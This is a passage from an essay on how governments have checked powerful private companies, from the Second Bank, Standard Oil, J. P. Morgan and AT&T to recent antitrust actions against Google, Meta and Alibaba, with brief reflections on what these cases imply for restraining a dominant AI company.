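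Glaeser and Shleifer's model explains why regulation might have been useful but not why it came when it did. They concede that reform lagged years or even decades behind the growth of large companies. They suggest that it had to wait until enough voters had been harmed by the railroads and factories, and until there were national magazines that could attack big business because they did not depend on local advertisers.

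### The power at stake and the coalition that checked it

The railroads had reached the second and third levels of private power. They had captured officials in some states, and much of the country depended on their service. They had little force of their own. Some states let them employ private police, but they needed state militias and federal troops to restore service during the strikes of 1877 and 1894. When the federal government took over the railroads during the First World War, the owners did not resist. Their defeat, like the break-up of Standard Oil, is therefore weak evidence of how a state would deal with an armed company.

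The railroads' lack of armed force also explains why the government could move so slowly and still bring them under regulation. They were no more able to defy an army in 1906 than in 1871.

The coalition that finally won regulation was broad, and much of it came from business. Farmers supplied votes, and so did merchants, oil producers and coal companies that resented their freight rates. Southern members of Congress were its core supporters in the 1880s, and city voters angry about corruption joined after 1900. These groups disagreed about much, but most could see the railroads' power in their own freight bills. An AI company that kept its prices low might gain as much power without giving other businesses the same reason to organize against it.

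## Antitrust and banking: the Second Bank, Standard Oil, Morgan and AT&T

In the 1870s, while John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil was taking over American oil refining, the price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 cents. Outrage at the company still pushed Congress to pass the first federal antitrust law. Naomi Lamoreaux argues in *The Problem of Bigness* (2019) that Americans feared a company of that size would crush its competitors and corrupt politics, and that high prices were never their main complaint. A similar fear had already helped to bring down the Second Bank of the United States in the 1830s.

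### Jackson against the Second Bank

Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816 for 20 years. Private investors owned 80% of it, and the Treasury owned the rest. Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States* explains that the bank held the government's deposits, made its payments and helped it borrow. Campbell, in *The Second Bank of the United States*, estimates that the bank did about 20% of the country's bank lending and held 30 to 40% of the gold and silver.

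The Second Bank also had power over other banks. Each state-chartered bank issued its own paper notes and had to exchange them for gold or silver on demand. The Second Bank collected these notes in the course of business and could force a state bank to lend less by presenting them for payment. Hammond (1947) notes that many influential banks resented this, which gave the Bank's opponents some rich allies.

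President Andrew Jackson attacked the Bank in his first annual message, in December 1829. Nicholas Biddle, the Bank's president, responded with one of the first nationwide corporate lobbying campaigns. By the summer of 1832 the Bank had spent $50,000 to $100,000 on printing and lent about $100,000 to newspaper editors and perhaps $150,000 to $200,000 to members of Congress, according to Campbell's *Nicholas Biddle and the Bank War*. Congress passed a new charter that year, but Jackson vetoed it, complaining in his *Veto Message Regarding the Bank of the United States* that wealthy people "too often bend the acts of government to their selfish purposes." He won reelection that fall by 219 electoral votes to 49.

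Jackson then decided to move the government's $10 million to state banks. His treasury secretary refused, so Jackson dismissed him and appointed one who would do it. Biddle raised interest rates and called in loans, and the country went into a slump that lasted until the summer of 1834.

Biddle had good reason to lend less after the Bank lost its largest depositor, but his letters in *Correspondence of Nicholas Biddle* show that he also wanted to put pressure on Congress. In January 1834 he told the head of the Boston branch that "nothing but the evidence of suffering abroad" (meaning among the public) "will produce any effect in Congress." In March a friendly newspaper editor passed on a complaint from the Bank's supporters in Congress that whenever it granted relief, it spoiled their predictions of disaster. One of those supporters, Senator Daniel Webster, had reminded Biddle the previous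 December that the Bank had not paid his usual retainer.

Biddle deliberately did what Fred Block thought investors do without any plan, and it failed. Merchants, farmers and several governors who had backed the Bank turned against it because Biddle's behavior seemed to prove Jackson's point about private power. The House voted against a new charter in April 1834. In July Biddle told the same editor that it seemed unwise to keep restricting credit only for its effect on opinion. The federal charter expired in March 1836, a little over six years after Jackson's first attack. Pennsylvania gave the Bank a state charter with the same $35 million of capital, but the Bank made bad investments and closed in 1841.

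Jackson had two advantages that governments often lack against a large company. The Bank's charter had an end date, so he only had to block a new one, and the Bank's supporters in Congress needed a two-thirds majority to override his veto. Other banks could also hold the government's money, so Biddle could make moving it painful but not impossible. The victory had a downside, however. Hill notes that the United States went more than 75 years without another central bank and had several banking crises in that time.

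### Standard Oil and the slow start of the Sherman Act

Standard Oil's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s. Lamoreaux attributes this mostly to railroad rebates rather than to better refineries. In 1872 a group of refiners and railroads planned to give chosen refiners a discount on their own shipments and a payment on every shipment by their competitors. While the plan still seemed likely to go ahead, Rockefeller persuaded the other Cleveland refiners to sell out to him. Violent protests by oil producers stopped the plan, but Standard was by then large enough to demand rebates by itself.

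The company also used its money in politics, giving $250,000 in 1896 to a fund to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president. Marcus Hanna, the Ohio Republican boss who ran the fund, had earlier warned Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, that suing Standard would hurt his political future. Watson persevered, and in 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the company to leave the trust through which its owners controlled the whole group. Standard obeyed, but reorganized in New Jersey, where the law let one company own others, and kept its monopoly.

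The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 banned agreements and combinations "in restraint of trade" and made it a crime to monopolize trade between states. For more than a decade it did little to stop large companies from forming. In 1895 the government tried to undo the sugar trust's purchase of four Philadelphia refineries, which had given the trust about 98% of the country's sugar refining. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that refining sugar was manufacturing, not commerce, so the act did not apply. Meanwhile, a federal court used the act against the leaders of a railroad workers' strike.

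Lamoreaux points out that states chartered corporations and that federal courts feared taking this authority away from them, so the judges were not necessarily protecting the rich. But the delay let many more companies follow Standard's example. Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations, and about a third of those combinations began with more than 70% of their markets.

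The journalist Ida Tarbell, whose father had been an independent oilman in Pennsylvania, published a history of Standard Oil in *McClure's Magazine* from 1902 to 1904 that made the company's secret rebates widely known. Standard's executives gave more than $100,000 to Theodore Roosevelt's campaign in 1904, but his administration sued the company in November 1906. A federal court ordered its breakup in 1909, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*.

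The Supreme Court upheld the order in May 1911, and UPI's *Supreme Court decision breaking up Standard Oil* (1911) reported that the company had six months to comply. Under the Court's new "rule of reason," a large combination broke the law only if the government showed that it had meant to shut others out of the trade. The summary in *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey et al. v. The United States* (1911) adds that judges should avoid a remedy that would cut off the supply of a necessary commodity. Courts may therefore treat a company more leniently when the public cannot do without its product.

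Standard Oil's lawyers had argued that it was "a fiction" to call its subsidiaries competitors, because the same people had always owned them all. The breakup preserved this common ownership, since each shareholder received shares in all 34 successor companies. Many of these companies kept to their old territories for years. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the stock, and his fortune roughly tripled within two years, to about $900 million, as investors learned how profitable the separate companies were and more people bought cars.

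Competition had weakened Standard more than the courts had. New oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had brought new rivals, and Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 70% by 1906 and 64% by 1911. Most of the other big mergers fared worse. Lamoreaux cites a study of 136 powerful mergers, 37% of which failed completely.

### The laws that followed

In 1907 Congress passed the Tillman Act, which banned corporations from giving to campaigns for national office, after the public learned that large life insurance companies had spent their policyholders' premiums on politics. By the end of 1908, 19 states had passed similar laws. The ban did not stop rich owners from giving their own money. Corporations still may not donate directly to federal candidates, but since a 2010 Supreme Court decision they have been allowed to spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates.

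In 1914 Congress passed the Clayton Antitrust Act, which specified offenses that the Sherman Act had left judges to define. It banned mergers that would substantially reduce competition, some forms of price discrimination, and contracts that forced a customer to buy one product to get another. A companion law created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to police "unfair methods of competition." Courts dismissed most of the FTC's complaints in the early 1920s, and Lamoreaux writes that business interests had essentially captured it by the end of the decade, though it recovered in the 1930s.

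The purpose of antitrust law has also changed. Early enforcement concentrated on how firms treated their competitors. In 1945 an appeals court found Alcoa guilty because it made about 90% of the country's aluminum ingots and kept expanding before anyone else could enter. The court was willing to assume that Alcoa had won its position fairly. Chicago School scholars argued that this punished success, and by the late 1970s they had persuaded many judges to ask whether a firm had made consumers worse off. That test leaves out the political fears that Lamoreaux finds at the origin of the law. It would have given Standard Oil a better defense, since the company's prices had fallen, and it would make a cheap and popular AI service hard to challenge.

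### J. P. Morgan and the panic of 1907

Without a central bank, the United States depended on private bankers in a crisis. In October 1907 depositors rushed to withdraw their money from New York's trust companies, which were lightly regulated banks. J. P. Morgan decided which institutions could be saved and made other bankers contribute to the rescue. The Treasury deposited $25 million in New York banks but largely let Morgan decide who would get help. One night in November he locked the heads of the trust companies in his library until they agreed to put up another $25 million.

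Through the rescue, Morgan's side also won a favor that Roosevelt would probably have refused in calmer times. U.S. Steel, which Morgan had created, offered to buy a competitor, Tennessee Coal and Iron, to save a brokerage that held many of the competitor's shares. Two U.S. Steel leaders went to the White House to ask whether the government would object, and Roosevelt said it would not. Five years earlier he had turned down Morgan's proposal to settle the Northern Securities case privately, but in 1907 he believed that a refusal might bring down more banks. The government sued U.S. Steel in 1911, partly over this purchase, but lost in 1920.

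A House committee under Arsène Pujo investigated the "money trust" in 1912 and 1913. It found that the leaders of Morgan's firm and four allied banks held 341 directorships in 112 companies with combined resources of $22 billion. Morgan was much less rich than Rockefeller. When he died in March 1913, he left about $68 million besides his art collection. He drew his power mainly from his influence over other people's money, so a tax on his fortune would hardly have reduced his power.

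Six years after the Panic of 1907, in December 1913, Congress created the Federal Reserve to take over Morgan's role as emergency lender. This was only a partial defeat for bankers, who had also wanted a central bank. One of Morgan's partners had helped draft an early plan for it. Congress added a public board in Washington, but the most influential official in the system's first years, Benjamin Strong of the New York branch, came from a bank with close ties to Morgan's firm.

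The Clayton Act of 1914 restricted the sharing of directors between competing companies and between large banks. Morgan's partners had already resigned from about 30 boards that January, when the law was expected. The firm remained the most powerful private bank in the country until the Depression. In 1933 a Senate inquiry revealed that it had offered shares below the market price to politicians and other influential people, and that Morgan's son, who now ran it, had paid no income tax for several years. Congress then ordered banks to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. The firm kept its deposits, and some of its partners left to found the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Congress imposed this separation 26 years after the panic of 1907 and repealed it in 1999.

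### Three settlements with AT&T

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) had bought many local telephone companies and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, facing an antitrust suit, it agreed to sell its controlling stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect independent companies, and stop buying competitors without the government's approval. The settlement helped independent companies survive but left AT&T with the only national long-distance network. The government took over the telephone system during the First World War, kept AT&T's managers in charge, and returned the system after a year.

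In 1949 the Justice Department sued to make AT&T sell Western Electric, the manufacturing subsidiary that supplied nearly all its equipment. The Defense Department sided with AT&T because the company did important military work and managed a nuclear weapons laboratory. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most businesses other than telephones and license all its existing patents without royalties.

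The Justice Department sued again in November 1974, accusing AT&T of using its local networks to shut out competitors in long-distance service and equipment. By then the company had close to a million employees. The Pentagon objected again, and in 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the administration to drop the case, arguing that the armed forces relied on a single integrated network, including to control nuclear weapons. William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division, continued the trial, and President Ronald Reagan did not stop him.

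AT&T settled in January 1982. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms, but kept its long-distance service, factories and research laboratories. AT&T's shareholders received stock in all seven firms. The settlement also allowed AT&T to enter the computer business. The seven firms had to maintain a central organization that the government could turn to in an emergency, which answered part of the Pentagon's objection. One of the seven bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

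The Pentagon's two interventions show how depending on a company can divide a state. Officials who use the company's services have good reason, even without bribes, to defend it against officials who want to restrain it. Their support helped AT&T keep its factories in 1956. It did not prevent the company's breakup in 1982, because the settlement gave the military another way to get what it needed.

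### Whether antitrust works

The 1956 decree let economists test what happens when a monopolist has to share its inventions. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares how often later inventions built on AT&T's patents and on similar patents held by others. In a 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the decree increased the number of later inventions building on AT&T's patents by 17%. Young and small companies accounted for most of the gain.

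The increase lasted only outside telecommunications, probably because AT&T still bought its telephone equipment from its own factories. A newcomer with free access to AT&T's patents had almost no one to sell to. The decree spread the company's technology through the rest of the economy without weakening its hold on telecommunications.

Other evidence comes from much smaller targets. Babina, Barkai and colleagues (2024), in *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity*, collected all 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the Justice Department brought between 1971 and 2018. They studied industries that sell locally, comparing each industry in the states where the department sued with the same industry in other states. After a suit, employment rose by 5.4% and business formation by 4.1%, and both effects persisted. Total pay rose faster than employment. Because sales grew less than employment,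 Babina and colleagues infer that output rose and prices fell, though they could not measure either directly.

This design rules out national trends as an explanation, because they would affect the industry in every state. It cannot fully rule out that prosecutors sued where an industry was about to grow anyway. The results also provide little evidence about breaking up a national monopoly, because there is no unaffected state for comparison.

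Crandall and Winston (2003) were much more pessimistic. In *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?*, they reviewed the research on monopolies, price-fixing and mergers and found no evidence that antitrust policy had benefited consumers much or deterred harmful behavior. They found some evidence that it had occasionally harmed consumers.

Deterrence is hard to measure because it consists of things that companies decide not to do. Lamoreaux describes a case in which it was visible. The three largest meatpackers jointly owned a company that they used to keep prices steady, and in 1910 the government brought criminal charges against its directors. A jury acquitted them all in 1912, but the next day the owners announced that they would dissolve the company. They had learned that cooperating so openly with competitors invited prosecution. One episode cannot refute a broad review, but it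 shows that counting convictions or price cuts can miss deterrence.

None of these studies measures political power, which matters more here than prices. The finding that firms lobby more after they merge suggests that blocking mergers could limit their influence. But antitrust did not stop large firms from becoming entrenched. More than 90% of the 100 largest American companies in 1919 had kept or increased the real value of their assets half a century later.

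### How close these firms came to sovereign power

None of the four came close to gaining sovereign power. Standard Oil influenced rules and perhaps some officials. The Second Bank, Morgan and AT&T reached the third level, at which the government depends on a firm.

| Firm | What the government needed from it | How the government acted | Delay | What the owners kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Bank | Banking services | Veto and removal of deposits | 6 years from Jackson's first attack to the end of the charter | The Bank, under a state charter |
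| Standard Oil | Very little | Antitrust suit | About 31 years from 90% of the industry to the breakup | Shares in all 34 companies |
| J. P. Morgan | Emergency lending | Central bank, then new banking laws | 6 years from the panic to the Federal Reserve, 26 to the separation of banking | The bank |
| AT&T | Military and civilian communications | Antitrust suit | 9 years from the last suit to the breakup, 70 from the first settlement | Shares in all eight companies |

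Biddle was the most defiant of the four. In February 1834 he wrote to a federal judge that Jackson was mistaken if he thought that having "scalped Indians and imprisoned Judges" meant he would have his way with the Bank. But Biddle could fight back only by lending less. He could not keep the government's deposits or his federal charter once the people with legal authority over them decided to take them away. None of the four had soldiers, so these cases, like that of the railroads, show that a state can restrain great wealth but not that it can defeat a rival for sovereign power.

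These cases are more informative about the government's dependence on private firms. The government prevailed when it could get a firm's services elsewhere, as it did from the state banks in 1833 and from the Federal Reserve after 1913, or when it could make those services a term of the settlement, as it did with AT&T. In November 1907 it had no substitute for Morgan, and Roosevelt let U.S. Steel buy a competitor.

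## Regulation of large technology companies in the United States, Europe and China

Since AT&T agreed to its breakup in 1982, the US government has asked courts to break up a large technology company in four cases, one against Microsoft, one against Meta and two against Google. None of these companies has been broken up. The European Union has instead written rules that the largest platforms must follow whether or not they have harmed anyone. China humbled Jack Ma, its most famous technology founder, within a few months.

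### The American cases

In the 1990s Microsoft's Windows ran more than 90% of personal computers. Netscape's web browser threatened that position, because programmers could write software for the browser instead of for Windows. Microsoft built its own browser into Windows and pressed computer makers to leave Netscape out. The Justice Department and 20 states sued in May 1998, and in June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split in two. A year later an appeals court unanimously agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but it threw out the breakup. Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy and had given secret interviews to reporters.

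By then George W. Bush was president, and his Justice Department dropped the demand for a breakup and settled. Microsoft had to share technical information with rivals and let computer makers promote competing software, under rules that expired in 2011. The case's other effects are hard to measure. Some observers think it made Microsoft too cautious to crush Google, then a young company, and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted him from building a successful phone operating system.

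The federal antitrust case over Google's search business began under Donald Trump in October 2020, went to trial under Joe Biden, and reached the remedy stage in Trump's second term. Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine on their devices. After a nine-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google held a monopoly in search and had broken the law to keep it (Department of Justice, 2025). The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025 and entered a final judgment that December.

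The second Google case concerns the software that places advertisements on websites. Google runs DFP, the main tool publishers use to offer advertising space, and AdX, the exchange where advertisers bid for it. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products together. The government wanted Google to sell AdX within a year, publish the code that picks the winning advertisement, and sell the rest of DFP if competition did not return. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Brinkema rejected all three proposals in a two-page order on 2 September 2026. Google must instead connect its tools to those of its rivals and stop favoring its own exchange.

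The FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to get rid of competitors. The FTC wanted Meta to sell both, although it had reviewed the purchases at the time and allowed them. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not proved that the company still had a monopoly. He found that Meta competed for the same users with YouTube and with TikTok, which had grown enormously since the purchases. The FTC appealed, and in August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the appeals court not to revive the suit, as reported in Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

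The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They accuse it of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and of pushing them to pay for its delivery service. The judge set the trial for February 2027. The Justice Department sued Apple in 2024, and that case is also awaiting trial.

| Case | Filed | Ruling | Remedy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Illegal monopoly, April 2000 | Breakup order reversed in 2001, conduct rules from November 2002 | 4.5 |
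| Google search | October 2020 | Illegal monopoly, August 2024 | Conduct and data-sharing rules for six years, December 2025 (both sides appealed) | 5.1 |
| Meta | December 2020 | Meta won, November 2025 | None (FTC appealed) | 4.9 |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | Illegal monopoly, April 2025 | Conduct rules for six years, September 2026 (Google appealed) | 3.6 |
| Amazon | September 2023 | None yet | None yet | 3.2 so far |

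The last column gives the time from the filing of the suit to the remedy, to Meta's victory, or, for Amazon, to December 2026. The appeals will add to these times. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* (2025) estimated that a full appeal in the advertising case could take 18 to 30 months, which would mean it ends in 2028 or 2029.

### How generative AI entered the search case

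ChatGPT appeared two years after the government sued Google over search. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), no witness at the trial in late 2023 described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. Judge Mehta wrote that the case now required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", which he did not think judges were good at.

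Mehta showed restraint partly because of AI. The government wanted to stop Google from paying to be the default search engine. Google had spent more than $26 billion on these payments in 2021. Mehta agreed that a ban could open the market to competition, but he saw two problems. Apple would probably keep Google as the default because its customers preferred it, so Google would get the same traffic and save the roughly $20 billion a year it paid Apple. Other companies relied on the payments, and Mozilla warned that losing them could put its Firefox browser out of business.

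Mehta added that banning the payments had become less necessary. Investors had once avoided companies that competed with Google in search. By 2025 they were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies, which he thought were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. He let the payments continue but offered to reconsider if competition did not return.

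This part of the ruling relies on a forecast that Mehta's own findings only partly support. He noted that Microsoft's AI improvements to Bing had not increased its market share, and that AI had "not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics." His concern for Google's partners rests on firmer evidence but is a troubling reason for leniency. Google's payments had made those companies dependent on it, and their dependence then helped to protect the payments. The Pentagon's reliance on AT&T had protected that company in a similar way.

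Mehta also extended the remedies to AI products. Google objected that it had not broken the law in that market. Mehta replied that the judge in the Microsoft case had extended remedies to server software, which was not at issue in the trial, because it might become the next threat to Windows. Google may not make exclusive deals for its Gemini AI app or its search engine. It must also share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, and Mehta rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could apply.

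The parties then argued over which products counted as AI. The government's definition would have covered almost any software that used the technology. That December, the court's second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) limited the term to products with a principal function of answering questions on a wide range of subjects. This covers chatbots but not the AI features in Gmail. Competitors that want Google's data must show every year that they still plan to compete, and must not endanger national security.

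The remedy therefore restrains Google partly by helping its AI rivals. This is a sensible way to restore competition in search, and it makes Google less likely to control advanced AI alone. But it places no limits on OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would not help if the danger came from one of them.

Brinkema reasoned similarly a year later. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that she thought AI might disrupt the market for website advertising and counted this against a forced sale, although she accepted that AI was less developed there than in search.

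### Working as designed, or too late and too weak

The government has now failed in all three of its recent attempts to break up a technology company, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out. The courts arguably did their job, because American law punishes illegal conduct rather than size, and a remedy has to fit the violation. Mehta found that Google had not used Chrome to impose its illegal restrictions, so forcing a sale of Chrome would have punished the company for something the government had not proved. He also noted that Google had loosened its contracts before he ruled. In the advertising case, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Google's executives kept offering new concessions during the remedies trial. It called the result "substantial relief" and stressed that Brinkema had rejected Google's claim that ending a monopoly is not a proper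 aim of a remedy.

Critics reply that a company found guilty twice has kept everything that made it dominant. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expects Google's control of advertising technology to continue. Montoya reports that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another when customers complained, and had violated orders from foreign regulators. Brinkema still preferred rules of conduct to a breakup, partly because a breakup would be complicated and the government had not lined up a buyer. Her rules last six years instead of the 15 the government had requested, and she rejected almost all the provisions against retaliation. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that the government had warned her that Google could adjust its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect."

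ABC News notes that shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45% in the year after the search remedies ruling, adding $1.3 trillion to its value. Much of the rise probably came from investors' enthusiasm for AI, although critics could cite it as proof that the remedy was weak. Some of the rise may have been relief that Google had kept Chrome.

The delays are better evidence for the critics. Google's contracts had closed much of the search market to rivals for more than a decade, and its share of American searches grew from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020. State officials told the appeals court in October 2026 that without a ban on payments for default status, Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google asked the same court to overturn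 the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Meta's victory over the FTC is the clearest case of harm from delay. The FTC sued eight years after Meta bought Instagram, and the judge ruled five years after that. If the purchase did eliminate a serious competitor, the law no longer offered a remedy by the time of the ruling, because newer competitors had arrived.

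The judges may well have applied the law correctly in all these cases. If so, the critics' complaint is with Congress, which could pass stricter rules. In 2022 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have banned the largest platforms from favoring their own products, but the companies lobbied heavily against it and the full Senate never voted on it. James Ely likewise blamed Congress more than the courts for the early weakness of railroad regulation.

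### Europe's rules in advance

The European Commission, the EU's executive, began investigating in 2010 whether Google favored its own shopping service in search results. It fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, is meant to avoid such long disputes. Under the act, regulators have to show only that a company is large enough and has broken one of a list of rules. They no longer have to define a market and prove that the company has harmed competition in it.

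The law presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets two tests:

1. It has annual sales of at least €7.5 billion in Europe in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion.
2. It runs a service, such as a search engine or app store, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

Gatekeepers must let users remove preinstalled apps and install apps from other stores. They may not rank their own products above competitors' or combine personal data from different services without consent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeat offenses, and the Commission can order a company to sell part of its business after systematic violations. These rules resemble Glaeser and Shleifer's model of inspection, in which officials punish a company for missing brakes without waiting for an accident.

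The Commission named the first six gatekeepers in September 2023: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The rules began to apply to them in March 2024. In April 2025 the Commission issued the first fines. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalized advertising. Each fine equaled about half a day of the company's worldwide revenue, compared with a maximum of more than a month's revenue.

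The fines alone could hardly have changed either company's behavior, but the threat of further daily penalties had some effect. Apple rewrote its App Store terms in June 2025 while appealing its fine, and Meta agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalized advertising from January 2026. Apple had earlier opened iPhones to other app stores, but charged developers new fees that made those stores less attractive. It also withheld some new features in Europe, blamed the law, and called for the law to be repealed. Withholding features was a mild version of the pressure Lindblom described, since customers who miss a feature may blame the regulator.

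The law's list of covered services has no separate category for generative AI, but its existing duties can still apply to it. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share search data and Android features with competing AI services. The Commission has thus begun to use Google's search business to help Google's AI rivals, much as Mehta did.

The US government has been the main obstacle to stricter European enforcement. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose rules or fines singled out American technology companies. That September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology under ordinary antitrust law, after objections from the Commission's own trade officials reportedly delayed the announcement by several days. Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. In November his commerce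 secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the United States could lower its steel and aluminum tariffs if Europe relaxed its digital rules. In December the administration barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the country.

European officials insisted that their laws were not up for negotiation. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threats made the fines smaller. The advertising case will be a good test, because the Commission has taken the view that only a sale would fix the conduct for which Brinkema ordered milder remedies (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). A company that cannot win in Brussels can ask Washington for help, as United Fruit did against Guatemala. The question for a country that relies on American AI is therefore whether it could control the company that supplies it while Washington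 was defending that company.

### China's campaign and its reversal

In a speech in Shanghai in October 2020, Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba, accused China's financial regulators of a "pawnshop mentality". His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise at least $34 billion in the largest share sale in history. Officials summoned Ma on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had personally decided to suspend the sale.

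Regulators also had a legitimate concern. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan ($260 billion) of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of its lending on its own books, so banks would have suffered most of the losses if borrowers had defaulted. On the day they summoned Ma, regulators proposed a rule that would have required online lenders to supply at least 30% of the money for loans made jointly with banks. But the timing suggests that the speech, or at least the attention it attracted, strongly influenced the decision.

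Chinese antitrust officials began investigating Alibaba on 24 December 2020. On 10 April 2021 they fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for forcing merchants to sell only on its site. Alibaba accepted the fine and publicly thanked the regulators. The campaign then spread to other companies. That summer the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York against the advice of Chinese officials. Days later, regulators had its app removed from Chinese app stores, and they eventually fined it $1.2 billion. In July the government also banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry.

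Ma largely disappeared from public life. In 2023 he gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than 50% to about 6%. The founders of ByteDance and the retailer Pinduoduo gave up their leading posts in 2021, though neither gave politics as the reason. Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan to causes that Xi favored. State bodies also took small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares, in units of several technology companies.

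Alibaba's shares lost about 80% of their value in two years, and foreign investment in Chinese start-ups fell steeply, though Covid lockdowns, a property slump and American restrictions also contributed. As growth weakened in 2022, the Communist Party's leaders promised to support internet companies, and a fine of nearly $1 billion on Ant in July 2023 marked the end of the campaign. Xi met technology founders, including Ma, in February 2025, and a law promising private companies better protection took effect that May.

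This easing suggests that capital has some structural power even over a government that faces no competitive elections. The Party changed its policy when it needed investment and jobs, much as Block would predict. But it had already forced the founders to give way, and it kept the powers it had used against them.

### Speed, will and legal limits

| | Google search (US) | Apple (EU) | Alibaba (China) |
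|---|---|---|---|
| Start of suit or investigation | October 2020 | March 2024 | December 2020 |
| Remedy or fine | December 2025 | April 2025 | April 2021 |
| Time taken | 5.1 years | 13 months | 3.5 months |
| Appeal | By both sides | By Apple | None |

Europe's figure makes regulation there look faster than it was, because the Commission proposed the law in December 2020, more than three years before it could enforce it against anyone. Once such a law exists, officials can act within about a year, but companies can still go to court and sometimes win, as Google did in 2024 when a European court annulled a €1.5 billion fine.

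China acted fastest because nobody outside the Party could stop it. Chinese law lets a company challenge a fine, but the courts answer to the Party, and a company that sued would have risked worse treatment. The lack of independent courts also made mistakes more likely. Nobody could make officials justify the tutoring ban before it wiped out billions of dollars of investment and many thousands of jobs. A government with this power could quickly stop a dangerous AI company, but it could just as quickly seize that company's technology or ruin a harmless company whose owner had criticized it.

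The American cases were slow even though prosecutors were willing to bring them. Officials appointed by both parties pursued Google and Meta, and Trump's FTC took Meta to trial in 2025 after Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had spent months courting the president. But political will can change, as it did when the election of a new president helped end the attempt to break up Microsoft. Independent courts protected the Google and Meta cases from political interference, but they took years and required proof of particular violations, so they would be a poor safeguard against a company whose power doubled every year.

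### Political power

No American or European case has clearly reduced a company's political power, and regulation has probably given companies more reason to spend on political influence. When the US government sued Microsoft, the company had only a small lobbying operation in Washington, and it responded by building one of the largest in the industry. Amazon, Google and Meta each promised $1 million for Trump's January 2025 inauguration while they were defendants in federal antitrust suits that his administration was about to inherit. In Europe, two campaign groups found that the technology industry's yearly spending on lobbying the EU rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025.

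American officials did consider political power. When the government won the advertising case, one said that Google's dominance "allows them to censor and even deplatform American voices," according to the Department of Justice. But the judge's rules cover how Google runs auctions and deals with competing software, not its lobbying or its influence over what people read. Even if the judge had ordered the sales that the government requested, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, would have remained about as rich as before, as Rockefeller did after the breakup of Standard Oil, and they would still have controlled Alphabet through shares with extra votes.

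China did reduce the political power of its technology founders, by making it dangerous for them to criticize the government. The Party gained the power they lost, and the public gained no more say over the Party or the founders. When Xi met the founders in 2025, Ma sat in the front row, but state media did not list him among the business leaders who spoke.

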